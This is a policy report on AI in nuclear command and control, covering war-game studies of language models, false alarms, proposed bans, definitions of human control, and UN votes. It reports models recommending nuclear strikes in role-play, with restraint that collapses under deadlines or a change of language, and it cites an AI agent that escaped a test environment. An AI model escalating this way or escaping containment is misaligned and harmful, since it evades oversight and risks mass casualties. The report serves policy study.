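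The models' answers in Jensen and colleagues' test also varied between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often.

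The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences about threats to national survival did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be reasonable, since only some states rely on early nuclear threats. The effect of language is harder to justify. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision about whether to destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

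Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. When told to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs, more than double the rate without the instruction. When told to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt, it launched in 37 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. Five of the nine models showed no such effect and launched in most runs whatever the language.

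GPT-5.2 appears in all three recent studies, and its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a named nuclear-armed state by picking one of five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Limited-strike rung or higher in 17% of games |
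| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 12 to 20 turns | Limited-strike rung or higher in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one last move when launching guarantees victory | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

Role-play of this kind can show that a model's restraint is fragile. If a deadline or one added sentence removes that restraint in a game, it cannot be relied on in a real crisis. But the studies cannot be used to estimate how likely a military system would be to recommend a nuclear strike, because an armed force would give the model its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. People would also read the model's advice and could reject it, and none of the three recent studies examines that step.

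Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A real user might therefore meet a refusal that the experiment was designed to avoid. The results also can't be used to judge software that sorts radar tracks, which need not involve a language model. The developers have since released newer models, which could be more or less cautious.

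### Finding hidden weapons

AI could also make a crisis more dangerous by helping a state find its rival's weapons. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive a first strike by hiding. Software could expose them by searching satellite images or underwater recordings much faster than human analysts can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this would push nuclear states towards hair-trigger alert, because each would fear losing its weapons and would take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Citing Geist and Lohn, they add that merely believing a rival can find the weapons might have the same effect. A state could then adopt launch on warning because of AI even if its own warning and launch systems used none.

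The effect depends on how close the search comes to finding every launcher. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and its enemy has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

An attacker that can destroy 95 per cent of the launchers should still expect several missiles in reply. If it can destroy 99 per cent, it has a better than one-in-three chance of facing no retaliation from those launchers. A small technical advance near the top of this range, or a rumour of one, could therefore alarm a government that had felt safe for decades.

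The chances of finding each real launcher would not be independent, however. A good type of decoy might fool the software about dozens of them, and a breakthrough in detection might expose them all. A country whose only survivable weapons are on a single patrolling missile submarine lacks the margin that many launchers provide, so its chance of losing everything is the chance that the enemy finds and sinks that submarine.

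There is little evidence that AI will make searches this good. Software can find only what sensors have recorded, and a quiet submarine in a large ocean may leave very little to record. The state that owns the weapons can also use AI to plan less predictable movements or design better decoys. But it cannot observe how well the enemy's search is going, and even an enemy that wanted to offer reassurance would struggle to prove that it could not find the weapons.

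Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command posts or nuclear weapons very quickly, without obviously crossing a line that both sides recognise. Their paper is mainly an argument against racing to build human-level AI, and it covers nuclear weapons briefly. It explains how the danger could arise but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

### What AI could make safer

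Serious mistakes in nuclear warning have happened without AI. In June 1980, a program that compared the faulty display with the sensor data would have flagged the mismatch at once. In 1995, software could have matched Norway's notice of its rocket launch to the Russian radar tracks. Both cases support better checks more than they support AI, since a few written rules would have been enough.

A learned model would be more useful for identifying false alarms than for confirming attacks, because it could learn to identify them more reliably. No one has recordings of a nuclear attack, but warning satellites and radars have decades of data on space launches, missile tests and reflected sunlight, all of which can look like one.

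A cautious state could use the model only to suggest likely innocent explanations for a warning. Officers would still see the original data, and the model could not raise an alarm by itself. However, an attacker would try to make its missiles look harmless. That risk might be too great for a state that relied on missiles in silos, but a state with submarines at sea could accept it because it could still retaliate after a missed warning.

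Software that reduces false alarms could still increase the risk of a mistaken launch. The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that a leader fires on one. If software removed nine out of ten false alarms but made leaders more than ten times as likely to fire on each remaining one, the risk would rise.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, telling people that the algorithm had been tested extensively raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that trust might not grow nearly that much. But those people had only read a description, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that years of accurate results could raise trust far more. The chance that a leader would fire on an alarm today is also presumably very small, so it could increase tenfold and still look small. On balance, a filter would probably help, as long as officers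 regularly practised with alarms that the software had got wrong.

Frightened people can also reject good information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Software does not panic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI advice could reduce the risk of war if developers made it especially reliable or rational. The language-model experiments show little sign of that reliability so far, although the Vincennes system is more comparable to a narrow identification system than to a language model.

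Cyber defence is probably the safest use of AI in NC3, and the Pentagon is already working on it. Software can search a network's own code for weaknesses and look for signs of an intruder, and neither task requires a judgement about whether missiles are coming. It could also make a crisis calmer by preventing sensor failures, or quickly tracing them to a broken part, since commanders may treat an unexplained failure as a sign of attack. Attackers can use the same tools to find weaknesses, so defenders gain only if they find and repair them first. Defenders would also have to stop the software from cutting off a suspicious link by itself, because a warning centre that suddenly went silent in a crisis might look like the first target of an attack.

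### Where the saved minutes go

AI could also speed up the assessment of a warning. In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to think after the briefing ends at minute 10. If software cut three minutes from the earlier steps, the president would have about ten minutes to think.

Software cannot change when the missiles come within radar range, though. The second confirmation, from radar, would still arrive between minutes 10 and 15, so the president would have only satellite data during the extra three minutes. The president could use that time to question advisers or call the other side's leader. An impatient president could also order a launch three minutes earlier, perhaps before the radars had shown that the alarm was false.

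The saved minutes give a leader more time to deliberate only if the leader still decides as late as before. This is likely if the country can ride out an attack, because its leader loses little by waiting. A rule could have the same effect, such as one that forbids a launch order until radars have confirmed the attack. If a country depends on firing its missiles before they are hit and has no such rule, its officers will be under pressure to use any saved time to make sure the missiles launch in time.

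Faster assessment could even create a rushed decision where there was none. Under Blair's procedure, the president has no time to think if a nearby submarine launches a missile, and would probably have to ride out the attack. If assessment took three minutes less, the president could launch some of the ICBMs on warning, and would have three minutes to decide whether to do so.

In conventional war, armed forces tend to use the time AI saves to strike faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and it helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Commanders in a conventional war have good reason to hurry, because targets move and the enemy is shooting back. A president whose nuclear-armed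 submarines are safe at sea has no comparable reason, but would have one if AI made those submarines easy to find.

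## Why is automated nuclear launch singled out for a ban, and what would a ban cover?

Even people who favour using AI widely in war tend to oppose automated nuclear launch, because a single mistake could kill millions and most nuclear-armed states would give up little by ruling out automated launch. A ban on launching without a human decision would be the easiest to agree on, but it would still let a leader order a strike because software had wrongly reported an attack. Preventing that would take either a broader ban on AI, which would also remove some useful tools, or a ban on launch on warning, which states with vulnerable missiles would resist.

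### What sets nuclear launch apart

States have struggled to agree on limits for autonomous weapons in general. Talks in Geneva among more than 120 countries ended without binding rules in November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted such rules quickly, but any agreement needed everyone's consent, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected.

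*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed: a clear line around what is allowed, a weapon whose perceived horror outweighs its military value, a way to check compliance, and few states whose agreement is needed. A ban on automated nuclear launch meets these conditions better than a ban on autonomous drones would, except that compliance would be very hard to check.

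Only nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas criminal groups and even individuals can buy or build autonomous weapons. Having so few parties does not guarantee agreement, because each refusal matters more. But a state has reason to give up automated launch even if its rivals do not, because it would be safer from its own malfunctions and a rival's automated launch system does little to make having one more useful.

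A mistaken launch is also irreversible. An armed force can ground drones that hit the wrong targets and correct their software, but nobody can recall an ICBM. Engineers therefore cannot make an automated launch system reliable in the usual way, by using it and fixing what fails. However, a launch ordered by a person is just as irreversible, so irreversibility is a reason to ban automated launch only if people make fewer mistakes than machines. The record of false alarms suggests that people can catch errors when they have time and other evidence to consult, though nobody has tested a machine in the same conditions.

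Su and colleagues report that some officials from states without nuclear weapons dislike the focus on automation because they fear a rule requiring human control would seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. Negotiators could add a clause rejecting that reading, but some nuclear-armed states might then refuse to sign.

Most nuclear-armed states would give up little of military value under a ban. Even General Karakayev, whose missile force had Perimeter on duty in 2011, said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his force had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing for routine tasks. His view could therefore change as the technology improves.

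A state that fears decapitation would lose more. Suppose it has no submarines and its leaders expect to die in the first minutes of a war. Under a ban on launching without a human decision, it could still authorise officers in a protected bunker to retaliate after nuclear explosions. It would lose its ability to retaliate only if the attack also killed those officers or cut them off. With three such bunkers, each facing an independent one-in-five chance of destruction, the chance of losing all three would be less than 1 per cent. But each extra bunker gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. A government that distrusts its own officers might reasonably prefer a machine, so it would give up more under the ban than the United States would.

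A state with very little warning might also argue that people are too slow. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. But a radar track does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries, however quickly software analyses it, so an automatic nuclear response could have turned a conventional strike into a nuclear war.

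All nine nuclear-armed states have an interest in avoiding an accidental war. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India, which had said little officially about AI in nuclear command, told a UN meeting in October 2026 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a state that automates its launch to frighten an enemy, like Russia in Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonia scenario, benefits from the enemy's fear of an accident, so it might refuse a ban or abandon one in a crisis. A ban would still be more effective against this use than against a secret backup, because the threat works only if the enemy knows about it, and announcing it would mean admitting to breaking the agreement.

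The rule is also easy to state. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* recounts. The commission recommended this even though it expected military AI to make finding and hitting targets faster and more efficient. But its wording does not define what counts as authorising a launch, and a government could exploit that.

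### Four possible bans

A ban could apply to the launch, the advice behind it, the whole command network or the policy of firing early.

| What the ban covers | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without a human decision | A dead hand triggered by sensors; a machine that fires unless somebody stops it | AI that reports an attack and recommends a strike |
| AI anywhere in the launch decision, including advice | Software that uses AI to assess a warning or propose a response | AI for maintenance and cyber defence |
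| AI in NC3 as a whole | All AI in warning, command and communications, including tools that catch errors or hackers | AI outside NC3, such as software that searches for a rival's submarines |
| Launch on warning | Retaliation before any warhead has landed, whoever or whatever recommended it | AI advice; a dead hand that waits for nuclear explosions; a first strike |

A ban on launching without a human decision would have to specify when the human decides. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, the president chooses responses in peacetime and later switches the system on. A state with such a system could claim that a human had authorised every launch. To rule this out, the ban would have to require that a person decide on each launch after the attack has been reported, and that this person be free to refuse. Perimeter, as Podvig reconstructs it, would then be legal only if its bunker crew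 were free to refuse.

The ban would also have to cover how weapons operate after launch. A person might order the launch of a nuclear-armed underwater drone, such as Russia's Poseidon, but have little control over it during the voyage. Depp and Scharre want nuclear powers to agree on limits for nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to include every autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise, a state could call its vehicles conventional and arm them with nuclear weapons later. But this would also restrict many conventional weapons, for which the United States requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than it applies to nuclear weapons.

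A ban on AI advice would need a definition of AI. If the ban covered only machine learning, a state could do the same job with software that follows hand-written rules, and the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 show that older software can be dangerous too. If the ban covered all software, it would forbid the warning computers that states have relied on for decades.

The ban would also need to define which AI systems count as advising on a launch. Shanahan wants leaders to examine the risks of AI in conventional weapons platforms, sensors and intelligence networks as well as in NC3, including language models that staff use to define a problem. A ban on all AI that might influence a launch decision would therefore cover much of the AI in military intelligence.

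A ban on AI in NC3 as a whole could restrict more systems in the United States than in China, because the American definition of NC3 is broader.

A ban on launch on warning would not need to define AI, because it would restrict when a state may launch nuclear weapons. It would have to describe the forbidden act in physical terms, such as retaliating for a missile attack before a warhead has exploded, because the terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" are used too inconsistently to define it.

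### A report with 97 per cent confidence

Suppose an AI system reports with 97 per cent confidence that an attack is under way and recommends a strike. The leader has six minutes to decide and approves it.

If the ban covers only launches without a human decision, the leader has complied with it, even if the report was false and the leader only read the number and agreed.

A ban on AI in the launch decision would forbid both the AI's assessment and its recommendation. The leader would have to rely on officers reading satellite and radar data, and could still get a false report in the same six minutes. Banning AI throughout NC3 would not rule out a false report either, and it would also remove software that might have traced the warning to a faulty sensor.

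A ban on launch on warning would forbid the strike itself. If the alarm was false, no warheads would land and the error would become obvious. If it was real, the country would retaliate with whatever survived, which might be most of its submarines or very little. This is the only one of the four bans that would reliably prevent a mistaken retaliation in this case, but it is also the most demanding for a state whose missiles are vulnerable.

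The leader can also conclude less from the 97 per cent figure than it seems. Unless developers corrected the model for how rare attacks are, the real probability of an attack could be only about 25 per cent, even if the chance beforehand was as high as one in a hundred. Even a real probability of 97 per cent justifies firing only if starting a war by mistake would do less than about 32 times the harm that launching early would prevent.

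The false alert that Petrov rejected in 1983 had also registered at the Soviet system's highest confidence level, according to the Irregular Warfare Center.

### What would count as human control?

The leader in the example is "in the loop" because nothing launches without his approval. But the phrase has historically meant more than approval. The Arms Control Association quotes a description in which people also "verify and analyze the information" from the command system and deal with technical faults. The procedure would meet this fuller standard if officers had checked the original sensor data before the report reached the leader, but not if the software's assessment went straight to him.

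The leader would be "on the loop" if the strike went ahead unless he stopped it within six minutes. He believed the report, so he would probably have let it proceed. The arrangement would matter more if he were unsure, because hesitating would then lead to a launch.

"Meaningful human control" is meant to be more demanding, and comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, says states think people need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. It also says people should be able, for example, to limit the targets, change the mission and switch the system off. These tests are useful for a drone that may search for targets for hours, but they fit a nuclear missile less well because almost everything that matters happens before launch.

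The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary by Nikita Gryazin, proposes a minimum standard better suited to nuclear decisions. Leaders must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The leader in the example has the authority, and six minutes may be enough to reject a recommendation, but probably not to find out why the software made it. He also needs to be able to refuse without losing the ability to retaliate, which is easier with submarines at sea than with missiles in silos, so human control depends partly on where a country keeps its weapons.

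Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find broad agreement that humans should control decisions on nuclear use, but states have not said which specific actions must stay under human oversight. France, Britain and the United States have promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Under a strict reading, "informing" would cover an AI system's report of an attack, but under a loose one it would be enough for an officer to forward the report. A pledge by China and the United States covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Saalman notes that what China means by human control remains unclear.

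Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules support them. That seems too harsh for a promise never to build a sensor-triggered dead hand, because that promise would rule out something dangerous. It is fair for the 97 per cent case, in which every government could say it had kept its word. States could remove much of the ambiguity by listing the steps a person must carry out: confirming that the sensors detected missiles, judging whether they are an attack, choosing the response, and sending the order.

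### The Rome Declaration and the firebreak proposal

*Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), known as the Rome Declaration, is the most prominent recent call for a treaty. It came from a meeting of more than 200 people near Rome in July 2026. The participants included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

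The participants said an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They called for an international treaty to ban the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. They also urged states to lower alert levels, move away from launch on warning, and review how vulnerable their nuclear forces are to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.

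The proposed treaty's scope depends on the word "reckless", which the declaration does not define. Banning only reckless integration would let states keep useful tools, and might attract governments that would reject a ban on all AI in NC3. But any government could sign such a treaty and insist that its own integration was careful. In the 97 per cent case, the treaty might allow the software if its owner had tested it thoroughly. Moving away from launch on warning would do more to prevent the mistaken strike, but the participants did not make their call for this part of the proposed treaty.

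The declaration does not bind any government. The European Leadership Network commentary describes the declaration's treaty proposal as worth pursuing but slow, and recommends voluntary steps in the meantime, such as hotlines that cover AI incidents. It also praises the proposed reviews because states could repeat them as the technology changes.

The Arms Control Association has made a more specific proposal. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by its director to the same assembly, calls for automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approves it. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. The proposal would also forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to select new ones during a nuclear war.

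In the example, the firebreaks would let the 97 per cent assessment reach the leader but would not let AI choose the strike's targets, so he would have to pick from plans that people had drawn up. But he could still believe a false report and order a strike, which is why Kimball also wants states to abandon prompt retaliation. Kimball's later article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), adds independent audits and regular reports from military officials.

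A firebreak is easiest to trust if it is a physical gap that a person has to bridge. An automated firebreak adds more software to the launch system, and that software could let a false order through or block a real one. Armed forces that want real orders always to get through will worry about blocked orders, so they may resist complicated firebreaks more than a simple rule that an officer must carry the message.

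Recent events have strengthened the case for some barrier. The European Leadership Network commentary cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. It accepts that this does not show a language model could break into nuclear command, but argues that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough. The details of the barriers still need work, and the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to draw up a list of specific measures. The partners plan to test these measures in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states.

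### Too narrow or too broad?

Critics of a narrow ban object that it would forbid something nobody plans to do. Su and colleagues report that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation, and officials in several nuclear-armed states already reject the idea. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. If that is right, a narrow treaty could reassure the public while governments kept adding AI to warning and advisory systems, where it could affect a human decision.

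Soviet engineers designed an automatic launch trigger, and Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American system, so a ban would prohibit something that some people have wanted. States also find it easiest to give up a weapon before any of them depends on it. A stronger objection is that governments might treat a narrow ban as sufficient. Negotiators could guard against this by requiring regular talks on AI in warning and advice.

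A broad ban draws the opposite objection, that it would forbid useful tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could improve planning, predictive maintenance and the safety and security of nuclear weapons, provided that people still exercise judgement in critical decisions. American laboratories already use AI in simulations that help keep the stockpile safe and reliable, and the current head of STRATCOM told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "integral" to the command's mission. A ban on AI in NC3 could therefore require the United States to remove working systems, some of which make accidents less likely.

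Su and colleagues doubt that states would accept blanket bans on capabilities, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. They suggest limits on behaviour instead, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent incidents between their forces at sea. For instance, such rules might restrict how AI-enabled drones operate near another country's missile submarines. They could make a crisis less dangerous, but would do nothing about a false report inside a country's own warning system.

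A ban defined by task could allow AI to predict equipment failures and look for hackers, but forbid it to confirm an attack, choose targets or send an order. This would largely answer both complaints, because it would restrict things that armed forces might want to do while still allowing most useful tools. Software that filters out false alarms would be the hardest to classify, because it also assesses warnings. Negotiators could limit it to suggesting innocent explanations for a warning.

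## What have states agreed so far?

No treaty obliges a nuclear-armed state to keep a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have promised to do so, and India says that humans would make the decision, but any of these governments could change its position without breaking a treaty. In 2025, 118 states demanded human control of nuclear command systems in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states joined them.

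| Date | Who made the commitment | Central words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Paper submitted to a treaty conference |
| September 2024 | About 60 states, including those three | Almost the same | Non-binding summit document |
| November 2024 | China and the United States | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after a leaders' meeting |
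| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in an American law |
| December 2025 | 118 states at the UN | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Recommendation |

### Promises made between 2022 and 2024

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise in *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Russia and China, the other two nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, did not join the paper. Any member can submit a working paper, and the others need not accept it.

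The promise covers warning and advice as well as the launch order, but it applies only to "critical" actions, which the paper does not list. Each government can therefore decide for itself whether, for example, software that discards doubtful radar tracks is critical. The three governments also call nuclear decisions "sovereign", which signals that they regard them as nobody else's business. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 applied the promise to a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so a machine that kept firing after the president had ordered a stop would break it.

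In 2023 the United States tried to get other countries to commit to keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control. It included a clause on this in the February draft of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, but removed it from the version it opened for endorsement in November. More than 50 states have endorsed that version, which contains no commitment on nuclear weapons. American officials may have dropped the clause to attract more signatures. States without nuclear weapons have no launch decisions to keep under human control, and some of them dislike wording that seems to accept nuclear use as long as a person orders it.

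The clause reappeared in the *Blueprint for Action*, which states endorsed in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul. They added that the clause was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which partly answers the complaint that it legitimises nuclear use. China attended but did not endorse the text, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Until 2023, as SIPRI notes, governments had mostly treated military AI as a question about autonomous weapons, and the REAIM summits gave them a forum to discuss its other uses.

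American support for these summits has since declined. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Chinese delegate promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" there, so his government was apparently not rejecting human control in principle.

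China made its own promise on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, and their wording is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision itself. But it included China, which had stayed out of both the working paper and the Seoul document and appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

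Governments that promise to "maintain" human control are promising to continue what they say they already do. No government had to dismantle an automated system, admit to having one or allow inspections, which is surely part of the reason the promises were easy to make. The promises may still have some effect, because an official in Washington or Beijing who proposed an automatic trigger would now have to explain why the government should break its public promise.

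### American law

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The policy covers how weapons function, how messages from those in command are checked, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

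This would count against the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, because the order could go out without anyone having to act. It would not stop a president from ordering a strike because they believed a false report from an AI system.

The provision is also weak as law. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, but set no penalty and withheld no money. Congress can also replace the section in any later annual act.

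In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, with support from both parties in the House. It would have barred the government from spending money on launching a nuclear weapon, or choosing targets for one, with an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control". The bill defined this as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. It would have restrained officials more than a statement of policy does, because the Pentagon may not lawfully spend money on something Congress has refused to fund. It would still have allowed AI to assess a warning and recommend a strike. The bill did not become law before the congressional term ended in January 2025.

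The 2022 promise was executive policy, so a new president could have dropped it without asking Congress. President Trump's administration had kept it as of late 2025. The best evidence is France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which a French diplomat delivered at the UN on 31 October on behalf of Britain and the United States as well. It reiterates the three governments' "long-standing commitment" in almost exactly the words of 2022. Washington probably endorsed the statement knowingly, because on 3 November the American delegate referred colleagues to "our joint explanation of vote", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. But a diplomatic statement commits an administration less firmly than a published nuclear doctrine would.

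### What the UN resolution asks for

Mexico began consultations on the draft of resolution 80/23 in July 2025, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as the first sponsors. Presenting the text to the First Committee, where the General Assembly debates disarmament, the Mexican delegate stressed that it would create no new process and have no budgetary implications. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) gives the speech in full. A French diplomat said that three countries could not support the resolution.

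In the resolution's first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", but it can only recommend this to states. An advantage of the paragraph is that it also covers systems without AI, such as a dead hand made of sensors and written rules.

In the narrower second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This wording does not cover a dead hand without AI, and it may not cover a machine that carries out a response the president chose in advance. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could each claim that the request was not addressed to them, because "nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for its five recognised nuclear powers.

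The Assembly left the details for existing forums to work out later. It called for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of states misreading one another. The NPT's review conferences are an obvious forum, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan told the First Committee that it is not bound by any of the conferences' conclusions.

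Some supporters of the resolution disliked parts of its text. A paragraph in the preamble about the technical limits of AI won only 94 votes in the committee, with 8 against and 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally by a disarmament group that follows the UN. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph because it seemed to confuse general digital faults with AI-specific ones and might overstate the chance that an AI error would directly cause a nuclear incident. The Swiss complaint is fair, and the paragraph also lists automation bias among the things that affect training data and algorithm design, when it is a tendency in the people who use AI systems.

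Egypt voted in favour but had the opposite complaint, regretting that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement while the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

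India told the committee that it had abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China and Pakistan do not appear among the opponents, so both must have abstained, assuming the paper counts Pakistan as a nuclear weapons state.

France, Britain and the United States said they opposed the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The criticism has some merit, since the text mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but none for warning or communications. However, Australia and Switzerland made much the same criticism and voted in favour, while Japan, also concerned about balancing risks and opportunities, abstained. The missing benefits are therefore a better explanation for a lack of enthusiasm than for a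 vote against.

Washington had a broader objection to UN rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that a separate resolution on military AI in general might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. This can't explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed the general resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5. They seem to have objected to the UN taking up nuclear command in particular. All three countries were being asked to explain decisions they call sovereign and to carry out an existing commitment in ways that others could examine.

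Russia gave the fullest argument against the initiative. Its delegate said that nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from the wider balance between nuclear powers, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss them. He called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on how to define "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so they could interpret any commitment in many ways.

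He was right about the definitions, as the 2022 and 2024 promises show. But the Assembly had asked states to develop common understandings of such terms, and Russia also voted against the general resolution, which set up informal talks in Geneva on military AI. A government that wanted the terms defined first could have supported those talks. Russia may have preferred to agree on them privately with the United States, which would fit its insistence that nuclear powers take the lead. Its vote does not show that it wants to remove people from Perimeter. Only a year earlier, General Karakayev had called it impractical to replace a human in the decision.

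Of the states that did not support the resolution, India came closest to agreeing with it. Its delegate said clearly that humans would take any decision to use India's nuclear weapons, and India repeated this at the UN in October 2026. India did not say how its procedures guarantee human control over that decision. The delegate added that AI in nuclear command was a complex subject that needed more discussion, that AI might improve command systems, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

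China had less to object to than the others, since the Assembly took note of its 2024 statement with the United States and urged other countries to make similar ones. It may have found the request to publish policies harder to accept. In the same debate, speaking about a different resolution, its delegate rejected uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said each country should adopt transparency measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions.

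Pakistan has warned about the danger more vocally than most nuclear-armed states. Its submission to the UN on military AI described the strategic risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons systems, particularly in command and control. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports that the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited". He also cited the cruise missiles used in the conflict with India that May. But his demand concerned military AI in general, so it leaves open who or what would assess an attack on Pakistan, and how.

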